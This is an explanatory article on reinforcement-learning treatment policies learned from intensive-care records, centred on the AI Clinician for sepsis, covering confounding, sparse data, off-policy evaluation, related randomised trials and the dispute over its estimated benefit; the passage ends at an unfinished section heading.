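# Treatment policies learned by machines that depart from medical practice, and how to evaluate them

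## How a treatment policy is learned from patient records, and why it can surprise clinicians

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's current condition to a treatment. Doctors already use something similar when they follow protocols, the written standards that hospitals and professional bodies issue for treating a given condition. Over the past two decades researchers have also computed policies from past patients' records, mainly using reinforcement learning, a method that learns which sequence of actions earns the most reward over time. Much of this work concerns intensive care, where monitors and laboratories record each patient in detail. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such papers from 2010 to 2019, 16 of which dealt with drug doses.

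Some of the resulting policies look odd to doctors. The best-known example, a 2018 system called the AI Clinician, often recommended different doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from those doctors had given to patients with sepsis, which is organ failure triggered by an infection. Such a difference could be a discovery, or it could be an artefact of the records or of how someone set up the problem.

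### States, actions, rewards and the Q-learning update

A patient in intensive care has falling blood pressure, and every four hours a doctor decides whether to give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The *state* summarizes the patient's condition at each decision, which in this simplified example is either low pressure or normal pressure. The *action* is the treatment choice, drug or no drug. The *reward* is the number the learner has to maximize, say +1 if the patient survives, −1 if the patient dies, and 0 at every step before that. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, for instance "drug when the pressure is low, otherwise nothing". The *policy value* is the expected total reward from treating patients that way. If 80% of them would survive, the value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

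Published versions have the same parts but are larger. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used 47 features from 19,275 sepsis patients. They split fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, which gives 25 possible actions every four hours. The only reward came at the end and depended on whether the patient survived.

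That delay is the awkward part. A patient may die days after a dozen decisions, and nothing in the record says which of them mattered. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, handles this by keeping a running estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action: the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. For each recorded step from a state s to the next state s′, it applies this update:

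Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward at that step, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each new observation shifts the old estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets what fraction of the way the estimate moves. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method in healthcare, gives the same target.

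Suppose the estimate for "low pressure, give the drug" is 0.2. A patient gets the drug, the pressure returns to normal, and the highest estimate for any action in the normal state is 0.6. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.37. Over many thousands of such steps, the value of surviving spreads from the end of the stay back to the estimates for early decisions. The learned policy then picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

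Two features of the formula cause problems later. It leaves out anything about the patient that is not in s, and the maximum selects the next action with the highest estimate, regardless of how many patients that estimate is based on.

### Why the learning happens offline

In games and robotics, a reinforcement learner tries actions and observes the results. Doing this with patients would mean giving them treatments that may well be harmful in order to find out how harmful they are, which nobody could justify outside a formal trial. Medical work therefore nearly always uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past records without trying anything on new patients. Those records reflect the clinicians' policy, the pattern of treatment that clinicians actually followed, which may or may not match the official protocol.

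Most testing is also offline. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested their models in a prospective human trial and two in a simulator. The other 45 used only historical data, either for off-policy evaluation (estimating a new policy's value from patients treated under another) or for looser comparisons with past outcomes. Most learned policies have therefore not been tested by having doctors follow them.

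### Clustering

Some methods that have produced surprises do not learn from rewards. One is clustering, which groups patients by the similarity of their measurements, without information about who lived or died. In the common version, k-means, the researcher chooses a number of groups, K, and the computer places K centres among the patients at random. It then assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. A clinician can read the groups as candidate subtypes of a disease, and a reinforcement learner can use them as states, so that "cluster 37" replaces a full set of vital signs and blood tests.

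The groups depend on choices that have little to do with medicine. Gottesman and colleagues used 100 k-means clusters as the states of a sepsis policy, then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting positions. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first in 26% of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. A policy that shifts this much with the random seed will disagree with doctors somewhere, and the disagreement may have very little medical significance.

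### Weak protocols and uneven practice

The hopeful explanation for a policy's departure from current practice is that the practice is poor or varies for no good reason. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of anti-clotting drugs given after a stroke, found that prescriptions for the same subtype of stroke varied substantially across 20 South Korean hospitals. Some of that variation may reflect differences between patients, but probably not all of it.

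Protocols often rest on weak evidence as well. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that randomised trials support only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes the main international guidelines for sepsis, rates the certainty of evidence as "low" or "very low" for about three quarters of its graded recommendations for adults. The rating is "low" for giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and "very low" for starting with fluid and adding a vasopressor if the blood pressure stays down. For patients who still have poor circulation after that first fluid, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. *Quality of guidelines for infection management in sepsis* (2025) examined 128 recommendations from 11 guidelines and rated the evidence as very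 low for 60.2% of them and high for none.

So a policy that contradicts a protocol is not necessarily wrong, but the disagreement is not much reason to trust it either. Low certainty means that the panel could easily be wrong, not that it is. A policy learned from old records is itself observational evidence, which such panels usually rate as low certainty to begin with.

### Objectives that miss the point

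A learning algorithm optimizes the reward it is given, which may differ from what clinicians are trying to achieve. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a reward based only on hitting blood-pressure targets. A policy of giving large doses of vasopressor would score well on that reward while doing long-term harm.

The list of available actions can distort a policy in a similar way. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) trained a learner that could only decide when to intubate (put a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than the doctors had. The learner had identified patients who needed more care of some kind, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the list, the excess disappeared.

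### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Doctors act on information that never gets recorded. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions the patient's appearance and the clinician's overall impression. If doctors give grey, sweating patients more treatment because of how they look, and those patients are also more likely to die because they are sicker, the records will link treatment with death. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and it can make a treatment look harmful when the illness caused the deaths.

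In an invented example, half of 200 patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug mainly to the severely ill patients.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 die (33%) | 18 of 100 die (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. But 33% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated patients, because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severely ill to begin with. A learner is then trained on these records, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. If the state includes severity, the expected reward for severe patients is 0.20 with the drug and 0 without it, and for mild patients it is 0.90 and 0.80. The policy therefore treats everyone, and at those rates 22.5% of all patients would die, compared with 30% if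 nobody got the drug. If the state omits severity, the learner can't distinguish severe patients from mild ones. Its estimates are then 0.34 with the drug and 0.64 without it, so the policy withholds a drug that works. The algorithm has calculated correctly, and adding another million patients from the same hospitals would not change the result.

Adjusting for severity with only partial information can leave enough bias to produce false findings. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, simulated studies of a treatment that doctors gave more often to sicker patients. In one set, the treatment had no effect on death, and the analyst could adjust for severity with a risk score of middling accuracy (an AUROC of 0.70, meaning that it ranked a patient who died above one who survived 70% of the time).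 Even when severity only mildly influenced the doctors' decisions, about half of the simulated studies with 1,000 patients found statistically significant harm. A larger sample reduces random error but not this bias, and with 10,000 patients the share of false findings rose rapidly to 100% as the score got worse.

As Gottesman and colleagues point out, an analyst cannot confirm from the data alone that the records include every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to make that judgement.

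Severity of illness can also bias the results through the reward. Rhee trained policies on 44,894 stroke patients, with a final reward based on disability three months later. The reward ranged from −1.3 for death to +0.1 for full recovery, and one version appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101, a tiny but statistically significant gain (p = 0.0002). The result also passed a standard check for unmeasured confounders. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition at admission and rewarded the policy only for doing better or worse than the prediction. The gain fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. Rhee interprets this to mean that the original reward mostly measured how ill people were when they arrived.

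That is plausible. If the evaluation had handled severity properly, measuring each outcome against a prediction fixed at admission should have shifted the value of both policies by the same amount and left the gap between them unchanged. But the adjusted reward also dropped a separate penalty for death, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of adjusting for severity. At the least, the apparent improvement depended on how the reward was defined.

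### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of a medical model going wrong in this way predates these policies and involves prediction rather than treatment. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the methods tested produced readable rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

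Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there was so effective. Caruana (2017) later added that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. In the drug example, hidden differences in severity made a good treatment look bad, whereas here the hidden fact was the treatment itself, which made a dangerous condition look safe. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had produced their good results.

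The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct that one fault, but they chose a less accurate logistic regression because nobody could inspect the networks to find out what else they had learned. When Caruana and colleagues later analyzed 14,199 of the project's patients with a newer type of model whose parts a person can inspect one by one, they found the asthma effect again. They also found apparent protective effects of chronic lung disease and of a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed, so the researchers' worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these effects too. An expert can easily correct this type of model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

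### Actions that few patients received

Coverage is how often the records contain the action that a new policy recommends in a given state. Low coverage makes the maximum in the Q-learning update dangerous. Suppose that severely ill patients who go untreated die half the time, and that the records contain only two such patients. There is a one in four chance that both survived. If they did, "no treatment" gets an estimated value of +1, the best possible, so the maximum selects it and the error spreads back to every earlier state that leads there. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general problem of optimisation amplifying estimation errors when it favours actions that the data barely support.

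Gottesman and colleagues saw something like this in their sepsis data, where the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores (a scale of organ failure from 0 to 24, where higher is worse). Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records held almost no examples of minimal treatment, so it ranked above treatments with known bad results. Any clinician would recognize this as an error, but a milder version in less obviously ill patients would be much harder to spot. Gottesman and colleagues advised limiting policies to actions that doctors have taken often enough to judge. On that view, old records are better suited to refining existing practice than to finding treatments that nobody has tried.

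### Errors in preparing the data

Finally, a policy may depart from practice because of how the data were processed. Frost and colleagues looked at records of insulin infusions and found that sorting events into fixed blocks of time can put a glucose reading after the insulin change it prompted, so that the cause of the decision looks like its result. Coding conventions can also mislead. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured the pulse or that someone had assumed it was normal. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues noticed only because they could see their model's heart-rate curve on a graph, and it had a strange shape.

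## The AI Clinician and its doses for sepsis

In sepsis, the blood vessels widen, blood pressure falls, and the organs get too little blood. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign estimates that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Besides treating the infection, doctors keep blood pressure up mainly with intravenous fluid, which fills the widened vessels, and vasopressors, which narrow them.

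According to *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), too much fluid impairs clotting and collects in the lungs and other organs, while vasopressors can cut off blood to the tissues, strain the heart and disturb its rhythm.

According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally given fluid until it stopped helping and only then added a vasopressor. They usually gave at least the guideline amount of fluid first (about two litres for an average adult). Patients who need a vasopressor have septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital. Nobody has good evidence on how much fluid a particular patient should get before the vasopressor starts.

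### Learning doses from 17,083 admissions

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to work this out from old records. They developed their system on 17,083 sepsis admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. They counted patients as septic if doctors had given antibiotics and sent samples for culture, and the SOFA score was at least 2. They excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life and the system would have learned from the stopped drugs as if they were ordinary dosing decisions.

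For each patient, the team extracted 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and the treatments so far. They took up to 72 hours of data from around the start of sepsis and divided it into 4-hour blocks, averaging or summing the measurements within each block. Such blocks carry the timing risk that Frost and colleagues found in insulin records. The team then used k-means clustering to group the blocks into 750 states. More clusters would have described patients in more detail but left too few records in each. Death and discharge were two additional end states.

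The actions formed a five-by-five grid of fluid and vasopressor doses, like the one Gottesman and colleagues used. The fluid dose was either zero or in one of four ranges, the highest being more than 530 millilitres in four hours. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

Q-learning works directly from recorded steps, but the AI Clinician started with a model of how patients change. For each state and action, the team counted how often patients had moved to each possible next state, and turned the counts into probabilities, T. The value V of following a policy π from state s is then

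V(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) [ R(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and R(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′. An algorithm called policy iteration starts with a random policy and calculates V for every state. It then switches each state to the action with the highest expected value, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

Suppose that patients in some state improve 60% of the time after a small dose and get worse 40% of the time. If the better state is worth 70 and the worse one 10, the small dose is worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10), or about 45.5. If patients improve 75% of the time after a larger dose, that dose is worth about 54.5, so the policy changes to the larger dose.

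To reduce the danger of rare actions, Komorowski and colleagues limited the policy to doses that doctors had chosen fairly often and discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Five is still a low threshold. The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations, and the 13,666 admissions in the training set supply at most 18 steps each, so there are at most about 13 records per combination on average. Doctors did not spread their choices evenly, so some combinations had fewer.

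Because the clusters vary from run to run, the team repeated the procedure 500 times, each time on a random 80% of the Boston data. They scored each policy on the remaining 20% and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower 95% confidence bound. The best score among 500 candidates is usually partly due to luck, so the result from the second database is better evidence of the policy's value.

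### More vasopressor, and on average less fluid

Patients in that database had received vasopressors 17% of the time. The AI Clinician's policy would have given them vasopressors 30% of the time, and less fluid on average. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, a later study of the same two treatments, found that doctors at other hospitals were also reluctant to use vasopressors, avoiding them about 85% of the time. It notes that most clinicians give two to three litres of fluid first.

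Patients had received close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time. Otherwise, doctors had given less than the policy recommended about as often as they had given more, so the averages don't mean that the policy recommended less fluid for everyone.

Doctors' vasopressor doses matched the policy's 58% of the time. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the policy would have given none 70% of the time, so the two must have agreed on none at least 53% of the time and on an actual dose at most about 5% of the time. When they differed, doctors had given less than the policy recommended in 75% of cases. Among patients who got less than it recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is in the second-lowest of the policy's nonzero dose ranges.

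Komorowski and colleagues defended this on physiological grounds. A low dose of vasopressor, started early, may maintain blood pressure with less fluid, and earlier studies had linked large volumes of fluid with worse outcomes. They saw their results as supporting that strategy, with the added advantage of fitting the doses to the patient. But much of the earlier evidence was observational, and Shapiro and colleagues warn that confounding by indication affects it.

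### The evidence in the 2018 paper

Komorowski and colleagues' main evidence was an off-policy evaluation using weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. They estimated the new policy's value in the test database at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' policy.

This gap is suspiciously large. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a survivor with a full 72 hours of records scores only about 84, and one with a shorter record scores somewhat more. A value of 84.5 therefore implies almost no deaths, in a population where 16.4% of patients had died in hospital. Other researchers have since disputed the estimate. One of the paper's own checks was also less decisive than its headline result. The team held the learned policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings. In 66.4% of these, the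 AI Clinician's lower confidence bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound.

The second piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations, and rose the further doses were above or below them.

The link between mismatched doses and deaths may reflect how sick the patients were rather than the effect of the doses. A patient who is recovering well doesn't need a vasopressor and isn't given one. If the policy also recommends none, the doses match and the patient survives. A large mismatch occurs only when the doctor or the policy chooses a large dose, which mostly happens with very sick patients. Deaths would therefore rise with the mismatch even if the policy's recommendations were useless.

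The publicity claimed more than the paper did. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* said the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decision 98% of the time. No doctor had yet followed the system's advice, so "beaten" can only refer to the model's own estimates.

The paper acknowledged several limitations. The team excluded some hospitals and patients because of poor data. The two databases needed slightly different definitions of sepsis, and the second recorded only deaths in hospital, not deaths within 90 days. The records timed laboratory results by when the blood was taken, so the system had some results earlier than the doctors would have. Delaying the results of slower tests by four hours did not significantly change the policy's estimated value. The team also acknowledged that the recorded data only partially capture a patient's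 true condition, and that the policy would need testing in clinical trials.

### Randomised trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Three large trials have since tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, although none used the system. The trials assigned patients at random, which avoids confounding by indication because doctors no longer decide which patients get more fluid.

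*Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock* (Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues, 2022) reported the CLASSIC trial. Its patients were in intensive care with septic shock and had already received at least a litre of fluid. Those in the restricted group were to get no more unless they met certain conditions, such as signs of severely poor circulation or obvious fluid loss.

The CLOVERS trial, run by Shapiro and colleagues, came closer to the AI Clinician's advice because it changed both treatments. It enrolled patients, mostly in emergency departments, whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid. For 24 hours, one group got vasopressors first and extra fluid only as a rescue. The other group got more fluid first, usually starting with two litres, and vasopressors as a rescue. In the first group, 59% of patients received a vasopressor, compared with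 37% in the second, and the first group started it 1.4 hours sooner on average.

Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) designed ARISE FLUIDS, the newest of the three trials, to enrol patients even earlier, before they had received the full amount of fluid that guidelines suggest. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* reports that the vasopressor group typically started vasopressors 0.4 hours after randomisation, compared with 1.4 hours in the fluids group.

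| | CLASSIC | CLOVERS | ARISE FLUIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 1,554 | 1,563 | 1,000 |
| Where | Europe | United States | Australia, New Zealand, Ireland |
| Median fluid, restricted group | 1,798 ml in intensive care | 1,267 ml in 24 hours | 1,140 ml in 24 hours |
| Median fluid, comparison group | 3,811 ml in intensive care | 3,400 ml in 24 hours | 2,248 ml in 24 hours |
| Deaths within 90 days, restricted group | 42.3% | 14.0%* | 16.4% |
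| Deaths within 90 days, comparison group | 42.1% | 14.9%* | 14.4% |

*Deaths before the patient had returned home.

None of these differences in deaths is statistically significant, and they don't all favor the same treatment. The monitoring board for CLOVERS recommended stopping early because the trial was so unlikely to show a benefit. In ARISE FLUIDS, the main outcome was days alive and out of hospital by day 90, and the median was 76 in both groups. Fewer patients in the vasopressor group had fluid on the lungs (0.6% compared with 5.0%), but Peake and colleagues warn that staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, which may have affected the reporting.

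In the trials, earlier vasopressors and less fluid did not reduce deaths overall, which weakens the physiological argument for the AI Clinician's advice. This does not refute the policy, because the trials compared two general strategies, while the AI Clinician tailors its recommended doses to each patient every four hours.

A treatment can have no average effect in a trial even if it helps some patients and harms others. Suppose early vasopressors cut the death rate from 20% to 16% in half of all patients and raise it from 10% to 14% in the other half. In a trial that enrolled both halves, mortality would be 15% with or without early vasopressors. A policy that picked the right treatment for each half would lower mortality to 13%.

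It is unclear whether such groups exist. Neither CLOVERS nor ARISE FLUIDS found a clear difference in effect between the kinds of patients that the investigators had planned to compare, such as older and younger ones. But the comparisons were imprecise. For patients with pneumonia in CLOVERS, the plausible effect of restricting fluid ranged from a 5.6-percentage-point decrease in mortality to a 9.9-point increase. Shapiro and colleagues think that more sophisticated groupings, perhaps using biological markers, might still identify patients who do better with one approach.

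The trials also left out many patients for whom the choice seemed obvious. In *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026), a physician's appraisal of that trial, Morgenstern notes that only 1,000 of the 2,080 eligible patients entered it. The most common reasons for leaving patients out were that they clearly needed fluid or had a condition, such as heart failure, that made fluid risky. The results therefore apply to patients whose doctors were unsure. The AI Clinician is supposed to help with the same decision, which, under the international guidelines, doctors are to make "based on individual patient and health system factors" (Guideline Central, *Mar 2026 SCCM/ESICM Sepsis Guideline Spotlight*, 2026).

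In a registry entry for a later hospital study, reproduced in MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the AI Clinician's developers estimated that it could reduce deaths by 10% in relative terms. This is a much smaller benefit than one would expect from a rise in value from 56.9 to 84.5. If 15% of patients die under ordinary care, a 10% relative reduction would lower the death rate by 1.5 percentage points. Shapiro and colleagues planned CLOVERS, with 2,320 patients, to detect a fall of 4.5 points. Detecting a fall of 1.5 points with the same statistical power would take about 23,000 patients.

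So the trials cannot rule out a benefit as large as the developers hope for, even from the average shift alone. To test the policy itself, researchers would have to randomise patients or hospitals to care with or without the AI Clinician's recommendations and compare deaths, which they have not done.

### Trial runs in London hospitals

The system has moved closer to clinical use, however. In 2018, IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* reported that the developers would first run it on live hospital data without showing doctors the recommendations, then check whether patients did better when doctors happened to choose the same treatment. That check has the same weakness as the dose-matching analysis in the original paper, because patients whose doctors agree with the system may do better only because they are less ill.

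The first run, XP1, took place in this "shadow mode". The registry entry on MedPath says that intensive care doctors were planned to assess the recommendations at two London hospital trusts, without the doctors on duty seeing them. The assessors would say what dose they would give before and after seeing the system's suggestion, and rate the suggestion on a scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". This would show whether experienced doctors found the doses reasonable, but not whether an unusual dose was right, because the assessors would be judging it by the practice it departed from.

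The next study, XP2, showed the system's suggestions to doctors as they treated patients. Its registry entry, reproduced by the trials site Syfrah (2023), describes running the system on dedicated bedside computers in four London intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants between February and June 2023. Doctors would record whether they agreed with the suggested dose, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. XP2 was a feasibility study with no comparison group, so it could not show whether the system saves lives.

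According to the entry, XP1 allowed the team to connect the software to live records and check its safety on current British patients, but the entry contains no findings. It was last updated in February 2023, and the status of XP2 is now "unknown". A search found no published results from either run. The developers' related publications include safety tests in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) and interviews with nine intensive care clinicians and nurses in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues).

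## The dispute over the AI Clinician's estimated benefit

Before any doctor had followed the AI Clinician's advice, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of its policy at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' policy. Less than four months later, a group at Emory University and Georgia Tech argued that the evaluation method had inflated the estimate, and the developers replied in March 2019. Judging who was right requires some knowledge of how off-policy evaluation works and how few patients it can end up using.

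### Importance weights

Suppose that a new policy recommends a treatment that doctors gave to only one in four patients in a certain state. Importance sampling estimates the policy's value from the patients who did get the treatment, and counts each of them four times to stand in for those who didn't. When a stay involves several decisions, the factors multiply. A patient with T decisions gets the weight

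w = π_e(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × … × π_e(a_T|s_T)/π_b(a_T|s_T)

where π_e is the new policy, π_b is the clinicians' policy, and π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s. A strict policy always chooses the same action in a given state, so that action has a probability of 1 and all the others 0. A single decision that differs from the policy's advice therefore makes the weight zero, and the patient drops out of the estimate.

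The basic estimator multiplies each patient's total reward R by w and averages the results over all N patients. Weighted importance sampling, the version behind the 84.5, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

V = Σ wR / Σ w

In a simple example, three patients each face two treatment decisions, and the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. The first patient got the advised treatments, which doctors chose 50% and 25% of the time in those states, and died. This patient's weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.25 = 8. The second also got the advised treatments, which doctors chose 80% of the time at both steps, and survived, so the weight is about 1.6. The third did not get the advised treatments and has a weight of 0. The basic estimate divides by the number of patients, giving (−800 + 156)/3, or about −215, which is below the lowest possible reward of −100. The weighted estimate divides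 by the total weight instead and is about −67.

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces bias. If only one patient in the data matches the policy, the estimate is that patient's outcome, even if that patient is unusual. The bias shrinks as more patients match. When Gottesman and colleagues tried estimators without this division on sepsis records, the results fell outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude. They took this as a warning about the estimators with the division too, since those rely on the same few patients.

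Nobody knows the doctors' true probabilities, so researchers estimate them from the same records, and the errors multiply across steps. If the estimate for the advised action is 10% too low at each of 18 steps, the final weight is 6.7 times too large. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) examines the effect of such miscalibration, first in an artificial task and then in sepsis.

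### Four patients in a million

The AI Clinician's records cover up to 18 decisions per patient. If doctors had a 50% chance of matching a strict policy at each decision, independently of their earlier choices, the chance of matching it on all 18 would be 0.5¹⁸, or about four in a million. The expected number of complete matches among the 79,073 admissions in the test database would be 0.3.

Real treatment is less random than that. A stable patient who needs neither drug may match a policy that recommends neither drug for block after block, and some patients leave after a day. So there are more matches than the calculation implies, but they are mostly patients like these. Gottesman and colleagues learned a strict policy from the same Boston database, also with 750 clusters, and found an average of 25 matches among 3,855 test patients. The matching patients had stayed for an average of 3.7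 time steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did in each state matched only 167 patients throughout, with an average stay of 6 steps. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote that paper.

Counting the matches still overstates the information in them, because one patient may carry far more weight than the rest. The usual formula for effective sample size corrects for this:

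effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For four patients with equal weights, the result is 4. If one has a weight of 97 and the others 1 each, the result is 1.06, so the estimate is hardly better than one based on a single patient. In the three-patient example above, the result is 1.4.

Softening the policy increases the effective sample size. A softened policy usually chooses the advised action but gives some probability to others, so a mismatch reduces a patient's weight without making it zero. Suppose again that doctors choose the advised action half the time and a single alternative otherwise. If the softened policy follows the advice 90% of the time, each match multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each mismatch by 0.2. With 79,073 patients and 18 steps, the effective sample size is then roughly 11. It rises to about 310 if the policy follows the advice 80% of the time, and about 5,500 at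 70%.

But the estimate is then for the softened policy. If that policy gives the advised treatment 80% of the time, a patient would get a different treatment at 3.6 of the 18 decisions on average. Gottesman and colleagues thought a softened policy might still suit hospitals, because a doctor could choose from several recommendations with different levels of confidence.

Another remedy is to cap the weights. *EHR-MPC* (2026) limited each step's ratio to 10 for its sepsis policy. Capping stops a few patients from dominating the estimate, but the remaining patients then no longer represent the right number of others. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) therefore includes an analysis with uncapped weights as a check.

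### Estimators that use a model

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying ratios. It resembles Q-learning, but it estimates the value of a fixed policy instead of searching for a better one. For each recorded step, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ Σ π_e(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in the next state. Q-learning takes the highest Q there, whereas fitted Q-evaluation takes the average under the policy being evaluated. After many rounds, averaging over patients' starting states gives the policy value. Every recorded step contributes, including those of patients whose doctors later did something different. The weakness is that where doctors rarely took the recommended action, the method has to extrapolate from other cases, and it may do so badly.

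Doubly robust estimators combine a model of this kind with importance weights. For a single decision, each patient contributes

V̂(s) + w [ R − Q̂(s, a) ]

where V̂(s) is the model's predicted value under the new policy and Q̂(s, a) is its prediction for the treatment the patient actually got. The second term corrects the model's error wherever there is a matching patient to reveal it. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the doctors' estimated probabilities are right, hence the name.

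With little data, the estimate can still be too high or too low. Suppose a patient got the advised treatment and survived, which scores 100, and the model had predicted 60. With a weight of 2, that patient contributes 60 + 2 × (100 − 60) = 140, even though the scale stops at 100. A patient whose treatment didn't match the advice contributes only the model's prediction of 60, so if very few patients match, a model that predicts too high will make the estimate too high.

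Gottesman and colleagues used a model that valued their learned policy at about 70, although with their discount factor even a policy under which nobody died would have scored only about 50 over an average stay. With a weighted doubly robust estimator, which used that model, the learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors. The apparent advantage disappeared when they switched to weighted importance sampling, which did not use the model.

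### The no-drug policy

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, began with a chart from the AI Clinician paper. For each of the developers' 500 models, the chart showed the estimated value of the clinicians' policy, the AI policy, a random policy, and a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors. In most of the models, the policy of giving neither scored higher than the clinicians' policy. Jeter and colleagues found it hard to believe that leaving patients with sepsis untreated would be better on average, and suspected a problem with either the model or the scoring.

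Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, attributed the no-drug policy's high estimated value to the scoring method. A no-drug policy matches only patients who received no drugs, so weighted importance sampling discards everyone else and evaluates the policy on the healthiest patients. They argued that this did not affect the AI policy, because if it did, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also pointed out that the clinicians' policy was closer to the no-drug policy than the AI policy was, but had the lowest estimated value of the three.

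Their explanation of the no-drug score is right. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same thing in their own data, where never treating anyone scored higher than every other policy. But the explanation supports most of the critics' argument, because the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors' simply by keeping healthier patients.

The two arguments for exempting the AI policy are weaker. The AI Clinician learned its doses from the transition model before any importance weighting, so a bias in the weighting would affect the policy's score but not necessarily its doses. The clinicians' policy had the lowest value because its evaluation involved no selection. Every patient's treatment matches what their own doctors did, so all patients count, including those who died. This is true regardless of how close the clinicians' policy is to the no-drug policy.

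The AI policy would have given no vasopressor 70% of the time, so untreated patients could easily have dominated its matches. The developers could have checked this by reporting the weights. According to Rhee, the 2018 paper did not report an effective sample size.

### Whether the policy could avoid the hard cases

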